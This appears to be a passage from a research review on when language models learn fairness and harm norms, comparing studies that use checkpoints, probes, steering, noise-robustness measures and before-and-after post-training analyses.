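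### Comparing model sizes instead of checkpoints

Larger models generally learn more from the same kind of text, so results by model size are a common substitute when results by checkpoint are missing. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese counterpart to ETHICS, reports results for two sizes of one Japanese model family, with 3.7 and 13 billion weights. Converting its whole-set justice scores in the same way as above gives these estimates:

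| Items | 3.7 billion weights | 13 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 82% | 89% |
| Justice: desert | about 74% | about 83% |
| Justice: impartiality | about 53% | about 76% |

The smaller model was barely better than guessing on impartiality, but it did reasonably well on desert and better still on commonsense. If the order across sizes matched the order during training, a model would learn to judge everyday wrongs first, then what people deserve, and later when to treat people alike. Fairness would then have at least two onsets, one for desert and one for impartiality.

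This is suggestive at best. Both models were instruction-tuned, because base models made too many errors to test, and that tuning may have helped with one kind of question more than another. The comparison also covers only two models, and a small model at the end of training is not the same as a large model near the beginning.

A study of a much longer series of models does not distinguish fairness norms from harm norms. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 75 model configurations on dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should spare. The distance between a model's choices and people's shrank in proportion to model size raised to the power −0.10. That distance would therefore be about 21 per cent smaller for a model ten times as large, and about half as large for a model a thousand times as large. The fit leaves half of the variation unexplained.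 Somebody dies whichever way the car turns, so the dilemmas show whom a model would rather save but cannot show whether it recognises harm.

### What base models can judge without labelled examples

Two earlier studies examined moral judgment and bias in models that had already finished training. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* (2021), Patrick Schramowski and colleagues argued that pretrained language models reflect people's views of right and wrong. In 2023, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported that sufficiently large assistants gave less biased answers when told to avoid bias.

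A newer method tries to find out what a base model can judge without teaching it the answers. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, applied it to four base models, using 1,024 items from each of four parts of ETHICS. The method, Internal Coherence Maximization, looks for the set of labels that makes the most sense to the model as a whole. It gives each possible set a score:

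score = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled items) − number of contradictions

Here xᵢ is an item, yᵢ is its proposed label, and α weights predictability relative to consistency. The sum is high when the model can predict each label from the others. The algorithm starts with random labels for a few items, then repeatedly proposes labeling another item or changing an existing label. It accepts proposals that raise the score and occasionally one that lowers it, to avoid getting stuck at a local maximum. The researchers use human labels only to check the result.

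In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the method raised accuracy on every part:

| Part of ETHICS | Simply asking the model | After elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 65% | 86% |
| Justice | about 58% | about 80% |
| Deontology (duties) | about 58% | about 80% |
| Utilitarianism (well-being) | 52% | 60% |

The researchers turned every part into true-or-false questions. Guessing therefore gives 50 per cent on each, which makes the scores easier to compare than the original ones. Commonsense scores are about seven points higher than justice scores before elicitation and six points higher after it. With roughly a thousand items in each part, sampling noise would rarely produce a gap that large. Whatever kept the base model from answering well when simply asked seems to have affected both kinds of judgment about equally.

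The larger Llama 3.1 70B rose from just under 80 per cent to 94 per cent on justice. Pretraining alone evidently gives a model enough to judge most of these cases, even if a plain question doesn't elicit the right answers. A low score from an early checkpoint is therefore hard to interpret, since a better method might elicit them.

ETHICS has been public since 2020, so some of its items may be in the pretraining text, which could inflate the results. Labels can also be mutually predictable for reasons unrelated to morality, such as a type of phrase that recurs in unreasonable claims, and this could inflate the results too. Xu and colleagues' probes picked up cues of this kind.

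Running the method on a series of checkpoints would be the most direct way to compare when a model begins to judge by each norm. One of the four models, OLMo 2 13B, belongs to a family with public checkpoints. The researcher would first need to separate the harm items from the other commonsense items. An early checkpoint could still fail either because it hasn't learned the norm or because it hasn't learned to use the labelled examples that the method puts in its prompt. Adding a non-moral task of similar difficulty, such as judging whether a purchase was sensible, would help distinguish these causes.

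### Gender bias over Pythia's training

Some research has tracked behaviour related to fairness across checkpoints, though it concerns how a model treats men and women. *Fairness Dynamics During Training* (Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) tested Pythia-6.9B on WinoBias, a set of sentences that each mention one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female occupation. In a sentence such as "The mechanic called the nurse and asked her to wait", the pronoun shows that the nurse is a woman but doesn't indicate the mechanic's gender. The model had to label each person "male", "female" or "not specified".

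The researchers measured how highly the model ranked the correct word and how far its probabilities were from complete certainty in that word, separately for cases where the answer was "male" and where it was "female". The model performed similarly on both until about step 80,000 of 143,000. After that, it became better and more confident when the correct answer was "male", and its performance on "female" fell behind.

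General ability improved slightly over the same period. Stopping training at step 80,000 would have lowered accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, by 1.7 per cent, and made the gap in confidence between the sexes 92.5 per cent smaller. A model can therefore treat people less equally as it gets better at predicting text. Increasing a model's size may have a similar effect. When a sentence did not specify somebody's gender, Pythia-6.9B put more probability on a gendered answer, especially "male", than the much smaller Pythia-160M did.

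The late change might be specific to this training run. Patel and colleagues tested only one run, on one dataset, and repeated the test five times only to vary the order of the answer options. An older measure, which records only whether the model picks the stereotypical answer, showed almost no change at step 80,000, so the finding also depends on how one measures bias.

Like other tests of group bias, WinoBias doesn't show when a model learned a norm of fairness, because it doesn't test whether the model judges unequal treatment to be wrong. The corpus contains both stereotyped descriptions of who does which job and complaints about unequal pay, and a model can learn from both as it gets better at predicting text. A researcher could check by giving the same checkpoints a sentence about a firm that pays male nurses more than female nurses for the same work, then comparing the probabilities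 of "fair" and "unfair". If the preference for "unfair" grew after step 80,000 while the gender gap widened, the model would have become better at recognizing unequal treatment as unfair while treating men and women less equally itself.

Alizadeh and colleagues came closer to testing knowledge of an equality norm. They asked finished base models to confirm or deny that members of 213 social groups have various human rights, and counted every denial as an error. The models erred in about 12 per cent of cases on average, and much less often when the statement was that a group *should* have a right than when it was that the group *has* it. The "should" version is the better test, because denying that a group has a right could be an accurate description of an unjust country. But even on that version, a model that answered "true" to everything would get a perfect score.

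### Information a model has but does not use

A probe can often read information from a model's activations long before the model's answers reflect it. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) measured this delay in six Pythia models at eight checkpoints from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The tasks involved choosing the right answer in various formats and had no moral content. At each checkpoint, Xun tested whether a probe could read the right answer, whether the model preferred that answer, and whether steering along the probe's direction strengthened the preference.

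| | Step 1,000 | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Probe can read the answer (AUROC) | At least 0.99 in every model | At least 0.99 in every model |
| Pythia-12B prefers the answer (AUROC) | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Steering improves the answer | In no model | In no model |

Pythia-12B took all of training to go from guessing to answering well, even though the probe was nearly perfect from the first checkpoint. Pythia-1B never scored above about 0.71. If moral judgment developed in the same way, we could learn almost nothing from the probe results for OLMo 2's first few thousand steps about when the model began to judge by either norm. A probe could start detecting fairness and harm at the same time, even if the two norms began to affect the model's answers tens of thousands of steps apart.

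Steering had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and better in one. Two or three of 48 results would normally cross Xun's threshold by chance, so each of the five exceptions is weak evidence on its own. As with prompts about violence in OLMo 3, the probes' near-perfect scores at the first checkpoint may mean that the wording reveals the answer. A replication on two OLMo 2 models found a weaker form of the same pattern.

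A model may use a concept even when attempts to steer it fail, because the best direction for reading a concept may be a poor one for changing behaviour. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions in which a change has the largest effect on later layers. The restricted probes were slightly less accurate than ordinary ones (90.4 per cent compared with 93.8), but steering with them worked much better. A study that steered checkpoints with ordinary probe directions could therefore date the use of a norm too late, and the error could be larger for one norm than for the other.

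Xun also found that files labelled as different checkpoints in one widely copied version of Pythia-2.8B contained identical weights. A norm measured across these files would appear stable during training even if it had changed.

### When steering begins to work

Two studies have followed steering through pretraining with concepts closer to morality, and they found that it starts to work at very different points. In *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*, She, Li and colleagues (2025) studied six emotions using checkpoints of CrystalCoder, a model with seven billion weights. For each emotion, they collected activations for pairs of scenes, such as someone cutting into a queue and a friend paying a compliment. They took the main direction in which the activations differed and steered the model's upper layers along it while the model wrote a reply. ChatGPT then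 rated how strongly the reply expressed the emotion, such as anger.

Adding the anger direction had no notable effect until about 68 per cent of the way through training, after which the effect rose sharply. The model could write angry text when prompted before it responded to this steering. Anger and fear became steerable earlier than sadness, surprise and disgust, for which steering also had weaker effects.

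The estimated date for anger depends on the method. Base models gave useless replies (one answered an insult with a notice about a New Zealand band's new album), so She and colleagues briefly trained every checkpoint on dialogue before testing it. They also multiplied the directions by the same factor at every checkpoint, but the typical size of activations can change a lot during training, so a factor that suits a late checkpoint may be too small or too large for an early one. ChatGPT rated every reply against the finished assistant's reply, which defined the top of the scale.

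In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) found that persona vectors could steer OLMo 3 7B within the first 0.22 per cent of its pretraining. Persona vectors are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits, and the study covered evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humour. To get each vector, the researchers had the checkpoint write about a character with the trait and about one with the opposite trait, kept only coherent passages that showed the intended trait, and took the difference between the two sets' average activations.

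They scaled the push to the typical size of the steered model's activations. They also described a character in the third person instead of giving instructions, which suits a base model better. Those differences may explain much of the gap between 0.22 and 68 per cent, though the models and concepts also differed. The true onset could be even earlier, since the method cannot work until a checkpoint writes coherent text.

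Here too, the traits emerged at different times. The effect of the evil vector levelled off by about 12 billion tokens, whereas humour still barely responded to steering at the end of pretraining. The researchers suggest that traits emerge earlier if they are common and simple in the corpus, which resembles the explanations based on word frequency and complexity. The early vectors changed substantially during training, and their cosine similarity to the vectors at the end of pretraining was only about 0.3.

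Evil is the closest of these traits to the harm norm, since the evil character tries to hurt and manipulate people. But a model could write a convincing villain without treating cruelty as wrong, just as a novelist can write one without being cruel. Neither study included an unfair character. A direct comparison would apply the same method to a cheat and a bully who are equally prominent in the corpus. The two might well emerge at different times, as anger and sadness did, and evil and humour, but the existing results don't show which would come first.

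### Moral framing and the verdicts of a base model

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) tested directly whether a base model uses moral information when it gives a verdict. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz took 100 dilemmas from *Game of Thrones* and the Japanese series *Attack on Titan*. They wrote three versions of each event, one sympathetic to the person who acted, one condemning that person, and one in abstract terms. Then they asked the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B whether the actions were justified.

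The verdict was the model's raw score for "Yes" minus its raw score for "No", before the conversion to probabilities. The researchers compared this difference between the sympathetic and condemning versions of each event:

| | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy in telling the two framings apart | 92% | 97% |
| Average shift in the verdict towards "Yes" | 0.04 | 12.18 |
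| 95 per cent interval for the shift | −0.09 to 0.16 | 9.48 to 14.82 |
| Cosine between the framing and verdict directions at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

Both the base model and the instruction-tuned model encoded whether an account was sympathetic or condemning, but this framing changed only the instruction-tuned model's verdict. This may be because the base model's direction separating sympathetic from condemning accounts was almost at right angles to its direction separating "Yes" from "No", as measured by their cosine. After instruction tuning, the two directions were partly aligned.

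To check that the tuned model used this information, the researchers copied activations from its run on one version into its run on the other. At layer 20, copying from the condemning version into the sympathetic one closed about 89 per cent of the gap between the verdicts. Copying in the other direction closed 52 per cent. The tuned model already tended to condemn, so it may have been easier to push toward condemnation.

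This result can be a poor guide to what base models can do. A base model may not treat "Are these actions justified?" as a question to answer, and then its scores for "Yes" and "No" would hardly depend on the story. Alizadeh and colleagues got good moral judgments from base models by surrounding each item with other labelled items, which shows the model what kind of answer comes next. So the base version of Gemma might use framing if the prompt included a few worked examples. Konrad and colleagues tested only one matched pair of models, although ten instruction-tuned models showed the same kind of shift.

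Work on other models also suggests that the mechanisms behind moral verdicts are at least partly in place before instruction tuning. Liga and colleagues compared how much each attention head, a component that passes information between words, contributed to verdicts before and after tuning. Each head's share of the total effect changed little, but the total fell by 48 per cent in the smallest Llama model and rose by 20 per cent in the largest Qwen model.

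The framing experiment also tests a different skill from applying a norm. Its stories involve both fairness and harm, and the researchers did not separate the two. A large shift is not necessarily a good sign either, because the event is the same however someone tells it. A judge who applied a harm norm consistently would not be swayed much by a sympathetic narrator.

### Testing whether a checkpoint acts on a norm

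Tests of whether models act by these norms could follow the method in *Principled Under Pressure* (2026). The paper asks an assistant what a third person, such as "Dana", should do in a situation, then puts the assistant in that situation and records its choice. A case counts as a judgment–action gap if the assistant reliably recommends an option that respects the norm but usually breaks the norm when it is in the situation itself.

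Base models need a simpler version of the test, which gives them the scenario and a list of lettered options. It compares the probabilities they assign to the letters, averaged over eight orderings of the options. The result counts only if the letters together receive at least half of the total probability, because otherwise the model is probably not choosing among the options.

The same procedure would work on checkpoints, using matched scenarios about cheating and injury. Many early checkpoints would probably fall below that minimum for both norms. A researcher should record no result for these, because counting them as failures would confuse learning a norm with learning how to answer a multiple-choice question.

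## What does later training do to each norm?

Later training seems to change how clearly a model represents fairness and harm, and how much each affects its answers, without creating or removing either norm. The changes differ more between model families than between the two norms. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, post-training made text about harm much more distinct, while in Qwen2.5 7B both norms became less distinct. Nobody has shown that one norm is reliably more robust than the other.

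### How much noise a probe can tolerate

Probe accuracy misses most of these changes. In OLMo 2 1B, the best probes for care and fairness reached 100 per cent within a few thousand steps, and a perfect score can't rise any further, however much the representation behind it develops. Reblitz-Richardson therefore measures how much random noise it takes to make a trained probe fail. For layer ℓ, the critical noise is

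σ*_ℓ = the smallest σ in {0.1, 0.3, 1, 3, 10} for which A(f_ℓ, h_ℓ + ε) < 0.6, where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

Here f_ℓ is the probe for that layer, trained without noise, h_ℓ is the activations of the test sentences, and A is the probe's accuracy. The noise ε adds a random number to each activation, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The threshold of 0.6 is ten percentage points above guessing. If accuracy stays above the threshold even with the strongest noise, the layer gets the maximum value of 10. A low value means the representation is fragile.

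A simplified case shows what critical noise measures. A linear probe splits the activation space with a flat boundary, and noise changes a sentence's label by pushing its activation across. Suppose every test sentence lies on the correct side, at distance d from the boundary. Accuracy under noise is then Φ(d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and it falls to 60 per cent when σ is about four times d. With d = 2, accuracy is 75 per cent at σ = 3 and 58 per cent at σ = 10, so the critical noise is 10. With d = 0.5, the critical noise is 3.

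Critical noise therefore depends on how far the sentences lie from the boundary. Repeating the same information across many activations increases that distance. If one activation puts a sentence 1 unit from the boundary, four such activations put it 2 units away.

### Larger activations look more robust

The measure depends on the scale of the activations, which is a problem when comparing layers. If a model multiplied all its activations by ten, they would contain the same information, but the distances to the boundary would be ten times as large, so it would take ten times as much noise to make the probe fail.

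In OLMo 2 1B, the typical size of an activation (its root mean square, or RMS) grows from about 0.13 in the early layers to about 1.0 in the late ones. Noise with σ = 1 is nearly eight times as large as the activations in an early layer but about as large as those in a late layer, so late layers would look more robust even if they represented morality no better.

Reblitz-Richardson corrects for this by dividing each layer's activations by their RMS, retraining the probe, and adding noise on the new scale. The table shows the effect on the pooled probe for moral words at noise levels up to 100.

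| Measure | Raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean critical noise, step 4,000 | 18.3 | 13.8 |
| Mean critical noise, step 36,000 | 4.7 | 15.0 |
| Late layers relative to early layers, step 36,000 | 7.1 times | About 2 times |

After correction for the changing size of the activations, the moral representations lose no robustness between steps 4,000 and 36,000. In raw units, they seem to lose about three quarters of it, but most of that apparent decline came from the change in activation size. Similarly, the critical noise of the probe for moral valence in context falls from 6.6 to 1.8 in raw units but rises from 4.1 to 5.9 after the correction.

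The remaining twofold difference between late and early layers may not be real either. The correction gives every layer the same average activation size, but some layers spread their activations over more directions than others, which also affects how much damage the noise does.

### Care and fairness under noise

The companion paper applies the noise test to each foundation separately in three finished models. One of them, OLMoE-1B-7B, is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its components. The table shows raw critical noise averaged over layers, with 95 per cent intervals where the paper gives them.

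| Model | Care/harm | Fairness/cheating | Sanctity/degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 4.81 (3.5 to 8.0) | About 3.8 or about 5.6 | 5.50 (3.6 to 8.6) |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 3.76 (0.9 to 6.7) | Between about 1.2 and 2.4 | 2.33 (1.3 to 5.3) |
| OLMo 2 7B | 10.1 | 6.9 | 10.0 |

The first two fairness values are inferred from other statistics in the paper. In OLMo 2 1B, the values for the six foundations average 5.02 and range from 3.8 to 5.6. Loyalty, authority and sanctity average 0.58 more than care, fairness and liberty, so the latter three must average about 4.73 and total 14.2. Subtracting 4.81 for care leaves 9.4 for fairness and liberty together.

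One of the six foundations has the minimum value, 3.8. It can't be loyalty or authority, because if either were 3.8, the other would have to be about 6.6, which is above the maximum. So either fairness is 3.8 and liberty is 5.6, or the reverse, which makes fairness either the lowest or the highest of the six. The same reasoning gives the range for OLMoE.

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no foundation is reliably more robust than another. Care (harm) has a higher value than fairness in OLMoE and OLMo 2 7B, and possibly in OLMo 2 1B, but the intervals are wide and overlap in all three models. They also understate the uncertainty, because they only reflect the effect of drawing the noise again. Choosing other test sentences would add more, since each foundation has only 16.

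The noise levels are also coarse. A layer can only score 0.1, 0.3, 1, 3 or 10 on the original scale, so moving one layer from 3 to 10 raises the 16-layer average by 0.44. Two such moves would change the average by more than the difference between care and sanctity in OLMo 2 1B.

The order of the foundations also differs between models. Care has about the highest value of the six in OLMoE but comes third in OLMo 2 7B, behind loyalty and authority. Loyalty, authority and sanctity together are slightly more robust than the other three foundations in both OLMo 2 models and slightly less robust in OLMoE, but none of these differences is statistically significant.

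After correcting for activation size, the average over all the foundations in OLMo 2 1B is 10.0, the highest value the test allows. Nearly every layer must have reached the maximum for every foundation, so the test could not show a difference between care and fairness even if there were one. It would need stronger noise and more finely spaced levels to do so.

Differences between models are larger than those between foundations, but they also depend on scale. All six foundations are more fragile in OLMoE than in OLMo 2 1B, by a factor of about 2.3 on average, which the correction reduces to about 1.2. OLMo 2 7B has about twice the raw critical noise of the 1B model, but part of this advantage may come from the test on the larger model, which allowed noise up to 100 and so let its layers score above 10.

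### Fine-tuning on fables, moral statements and Darwin

Critical noise can also show whether further training on moral text changes a model's moral representations. Reblitz-Richardson tested this on the step-1,000 checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B, using LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small number of added ones. Three copies of the checkpoint trained for 1,000 more steps, each on a different text:

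| Training text | Tokens | Loss, start to end | Best-layer accuracy | Mean critical noise | Fragile layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Grimms and Andersen | 247,000 | 4.3 to 4.0 | 74% | 7.38 | 6 of 16 |
| Repeated moral statements, such as "Stealing is wrong" | 500,000 | 5.5 to 1.0 | 75% | 5.63 | 10 of 16 |
| Neutral text by Charles Darwin | 420,000 | 5.0 to 4.4 | 75% | 6.94 | 7 of 16 |

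Loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. It fell steeply on the moral statements, which shows that the model almost memorised them. But the probe distinguished moral sentences from neutral ones no better than it did after training on the fables or Darwin, and it failed at lower noise. Repeated training on statements such as "stealing is wrong" seems to have left the model's moral representations more fragile than training on Darwin did.

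Reblitz-Richardson suggests that the model learned narrow patterns for the repeated sentence templates. A probe can still use these patterns, but the sentences then lie close to its decision boundary, so a little noise can change how the probe classifies them. Fables put moral content in varied stories, so the model can't rely on one template.

Activation size also complicates this comparison, because the model trained on moral statements ended up with activations about 10 per cent smaller than those of the other two. The author therefore repeated the experiment and calculated critical noise directly from the distances between sentences and the boundary, instead of trying five noise levels. In raw units, critical noise was 2.90 for the moral statements, compared with 4.11 and 4.63 for the two natural texts. After correcting for activation size, it was 1.37, compared with 1.75 and 1.87.

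After the correction, the model trained on moral statements was still the most fragile, though only just. The corrected difference between fables and statements was 0.44, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.01 to 0.91. According to the paper, the correction removes about two thirds of the raw gap, but much of that is a change of units. The correction divides by the typical size of the models' activations, which is between 2.2 and 2.5, so it shrinks any gap by more than half. The critical noise for statements was 29 to 37 per cent below that for the other texts before the correction and 22 to 27 per cent below it afterwards.

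The experiment can't separate the effect of moral content from that of repetition. That would require a fourth copy trained on repeated statements with no moral content, such as "Gold is heavy". If that copy became equally fragile, repetition would be the cause. The texts also differ in length, so training on about two million tokens (two passages of 1,024 tokens per step) meant roughly eight passes through the fables but only four through the statements. Each version of the experiment trained only one copy per text, so chance differences between training runs could also account for some of the gap.

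The probe covered all six foundations at once, so the results don't show whether fairness or harm weakened more. A follow-up experiment could train one copy of the model on statements such as "Cheating is wrong" and another on statements such as "Hitting is wrong", then test both norms in each copy. If the fairness statements weakened only the fairness probe, the damage would be specific to that norm, but if they weakened both probes equally, the repetitive format would probably be the cause.

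### Measuring separation before and after post-training

Actual post-training is much more extensive than 1,000 steps of LoRA. Yu and colleagues studied its effects by comparing seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions. The models come from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral families and have between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

For each foundation, the researchers computed a concept direction from more than 200 short scenarios, using breaches of social convention as the contrast. They then tested the direction on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. A direction that merely picked up the style of the scenarios would probably fail this test.

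Each post gets a score, which is the component of its activations along the direction. The researchers compared the scores of posts about the foundation with those of a baseline group, using the standardised Wasserstein distance:

separation = W₁ / σ_pooled

W₁ is the average distance one group's scores would have to move to match the other group's, and σ_pooled is the typical spread of scores within the groups. Suppose three posts about fairness score 3, 5 and 7, and three baseline posts score 2, 4 and 6. Each fairness score has to move by 1, and the standard deviation within each group is 2, so the separation is 1/2 = 0.5. Multiplying all the activations by ten would multiply both W₁ and σ_pooled by ten and leave the separation unchanged, so this measure avoids the main problem with raw critical noise.

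All five foundations were separable from the baseline in all seven base models, with values from 0.16 to 0.71, so the models had evidently learned to represent care and fairness before instruction tuning. The separation was modest, though, with a median AUROC of 0.61 for authority, the most separable foundation, where guessing gives 0.5. The OLMo probes scored much higher because their test sentences resembled their training sentences.

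These values come from the best layer for each model and foundation, which inflates them. The researchers also considered only layers in which posts about the foundation correctly scored higher than the baseline. A direction that pointed the wrong way in a third of the layers could therefore still count as a success.

### How the seven pairs changed

| Pair | Change in separation after post-training | Consequence for care and fairness |
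|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Care rises by 0.35 | Care becomes much clearer; the fairness direction is unreliable before and after |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No foundation changes by more than 0.14 | Both change little, but the fairness direction becomes more consistent |
| Qwen2.5 7B | All five foundations fall, by 0.09 to 0.34 | Both become less distinct |
| Qwen2.5 14B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 30B | Mild changes, mostly falls | Neither changes dramatically |
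| Mistral 7B | Sanctity rises by 0.25 | The most notable gain is in neither norm |

The effect of post-training seems to depend more on the developers' training methods than on the norms themselves. If post-training generally favoured one norm, that norm should gain in most pairs, but care gains a lot in one Llama model and loses ground in Qwen2.5 7B.

Yu and colleagues' method makes declines more likely to appear. For each foundation, they measured both models at the layer where the base model did best. The base model's result at that layer is partly luck, and the tuned model may do better at another layer. When they compared each version at its own best layer, the tuned Qwen2.5 models were typically lower or about the same. The declines in Qwen may therefore be smaller than the table suggests, while the rise in Llama is more convincing because it goes against this bias.

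The results also depend somewhat on the choice of measure. Replacing the Wasserstein distance with AUROC reversed the direction of change in five of the 35 combinations of model pair and foundation.

Care and fairness differ most clearly in the Llama models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, posts about fairness scored lower than the baseline at the layer where the two groups were furthest apart, so the fairness direction was reversed. Some of this reversal persisted after instruction tuning, and the fairness scores still overlapped heavily with the baseline. The fairness direction was also reversed in the base version of the 70B model, but not in its instruction-tuned version. The researchers do not report a similar problem with care in any of the four models.

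Post-training made the directions in both Llama models more consistent overall. Averaged over the five foundations, the share of layers with a reversed direction fell from 33 to 4 per cent in the 8B model and from 25 to 3 per cent in the 70B model. Fairness can't account for all the reversals in the 70B base model, because even a fairness direction that was reversed in every layer would have contributed only 20 percentage points to the average.

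A reversed direction means that a direction computed from short scenarios about unfairness fails to pick out Reddit posts about fairness, not that the model approves of cheating. People on Reddit argue about pay, court rulings and moderators, while a typical scenario describes a student copying in an exam. Posts about suffering may resemble the care scenarios more closely, which would make care look better represented even if the model understood both norms equally well.

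Yu and colleagues also measured how far apart the foundations are. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care. The two exceptions were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 32B. Six of the seven base models already showed the pattern, so post-training did not create it, although fairness, loyalty and authority formed an especially tight group in three of the tuned models. The researchers suggest that both pretraining and post-training reward compliance, which would move fairness closer to rules and authority. Another possible explanation is that text about fairness mentions rules, courts and bosses more often than text about care does.

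### The shift in Llama's features

The separation measure treats each norm as a single direction. To look for smaller components, Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a model's activations into many features. Llama 3.1 8B's activations were split into about 131,000 features, with only a few dozen active for any token. They calculated the cosine between each feature's direction and a foundation's direction, then averaged the ten highest values. A high average means some features closely match the foundation.

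In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the model's features matched the loyalty and fairness foundations most strongly. In the instruction-tuned version, the strongest matches were with care and sanctity, and the layer with the best matches moved from 19 to 15. Post-training may have replaced fairness with care among the best-matched foundations.

But the two versions had different autoencoders. The base model's autoencoder came from a project called Llama Scope and was trained on general web text. The tuned model's autoencoder used a different rule for choosing active features and was trained partly on chatbot conversations. Conversations in which people ask for help could well produce more features about suffering, even if the language model had not changed. Applying one autoencoder to both versions would help show whether the difference comes from the model or the autoencoder.

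The feature names also call for some caution. In the tuned model, one feature that matched care responded to graphic descriptions of suffering and atrocity, which fits the harm norm well. But one feature labelled as fairness responded to passages about the strength of evidence in medical studies, and another to laws and institutional decisions. Both topics are at most loosely related to a norm against cheating, so a strong match for "fairness" may partly reflect official or legal language.

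### Steering care and fairness

Yu and colleagues also measured how strongly steering along each foundation's direction changed a model's score for that foundation on their moral questionnaire, which uses a five-point scale. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the score rose by this much for each unit added:

| Foundation | Change in score per unit |
|---|---|
| Care | 0.239 |
| Fairness | 0.191 |
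| Sanctity | 0.187 |
| Loyalty | 0.081 |
| Authority | 0.041 |

Care responded to steering about 25 per cent more strongly than fairness, and both responded much more than loyalty or authority. The gap between care and fairness is hard to interpret because the researchers steered each foundation at whichever layer gave the steepest reliable response, so the two figures may come from different layers. The fairness score also averages questions about equality and proportionality, so steering that made the model favour equal shares more and rewards for merit less could leave the average almost unchanged.

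Post-training changed how easily the models could be steered, and the direction of the change again depended on the model family. To compare models, the researchers measured each push as a fraction of the typical size of the activations. The slope of the score against this fraction rose from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral 7B. A push one fifth as large as the activations would therefore move a score in Llama by about 0.08 points before post-training and 0.28 after. In the Qwen models, the response became two to four times weaker.

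These changes match those in separation, which rose in Llama and Mistral and mostly fell in Qwen. This makes it more likely that post-training altered the moral representations. But base models may respond weakly because they don't treat a questionnaire as something to answer, a problem that also affected the base version of Gemma in *Decoded but Unused*. That can't explain the Qwen results, where the base models responded more strongly than the post-trained ones.

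Steering worked reliably in 68 of 70 cases. Both failures were in the instruction-tuned Qwen3 30B, for care and authority, so fairness passed in all 14 models and care in 13. This difference is not evidence that care is harder to steer, because something was wrong with how the researchers read this model's answers. When they used the same method on MMLU, a general knowledge test with four options per question, the model scored 26 per cent, which is close to guessing. The base version scored 76 per cent.

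### Which stage of post-training changes a model's values?

Comparing models before and after post-training can't show which stage caused a change. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Then, in preference training, it learns to produce answers that people or other models rate more highly. Ai2 has published OLMo 2 models from successive stages, so researchers could measure the separation of care and fairness after each one.

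Supervised fine-tuning seems to affect expressed values in general more than preference training does. In *Value Drifts*, Mehar Bhatia and colleagues (2025) tracked the positions that Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models took on value-laden questions through both stages. Supervised fine-tuning largely established those positions, and preference training seldom changed them much. Different preference-training algorithms also led to different outcomes on the same data.

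The way preference training works helps to explain why it might leave a norm alone. A common approach uses a reward model, which gives each answer a score r. Given two answers, A and B, it estimates the probability that people prefer A as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the scores until preferred answers tend to score higher. Only the difference between the two answers' scores matters. If both answers to a question about splitting a bonus are equally fair, and people prefer A because it is clearer, the comparison trains the reward model to favor clarity, not fairness. A dataset with many pairs in which one answer is cruel but few in which one is unfair would strengthen the harm norm more than the fairness norm. Counting such pairs in public preference datasets would be an easy way to predict which of the two norms preference training will affect.

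Reward models also inherit values from pretraining. Developers usually build one from an existing language model by replacing its output layer with one that produces a single score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Brian Christian and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading open-weight reward models. Those built from Llama tended to favour words about agency, such as achievement and freedom, while those built from Google's Gemma tended to favour words about communion, such as love and friendship.

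The difference remained when the researchers trained reward models from both families on the same preference data in the same way, and when they varied the source and amount of that data. They traced it to the probabilities that the underlying language models assign to words. Pretraining can therefore influence an assistant's values both through the model that developers tune and through the reward model that scores its answers.

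Agency and communion don't correspond to fairness and harm. Communion is closer to care, but a reward model that scores the word "friendship" highly may still give a high score to advice that hurts someone. A test of the two norms would give reward models some pairs of answers that differ only in whether they recommend cheating, and others that differ only in whether they recommend hurting someone. Comparing the score gaps across reward models trained from different base models on the same preference data would show whether either norm carries over from pretraining.

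## Do norms learned earlier resist later fine-tuning?

What a model learns during pretraining often survives later fine-tuning better than what it learns afterwards, but this doesn't show that whatever a model learns first lasts longest. Showing that would take an experiment that varies only when the training happens and keeps its content and amount the same. No known experiment has done this for fairness and harm norms, and the closest ones, on other material, give mixed results.

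*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites research on safety training as evidence that the stage at which data enters training determines how durably it shapes a model. But in much of that research, the models that got the data earlier also got more of it.

### The closest test used text about music

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, came closest to holding the amount of training data constant. They pretrained small models on about 10 billion tokens of web text, post-trained them on music text, and then fine-tuned them on chemistry. Every model trained on the same music text exactly once, and the models differed only in how much of it (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent) the researchers mixed into pretraining instead of saving for post-training.

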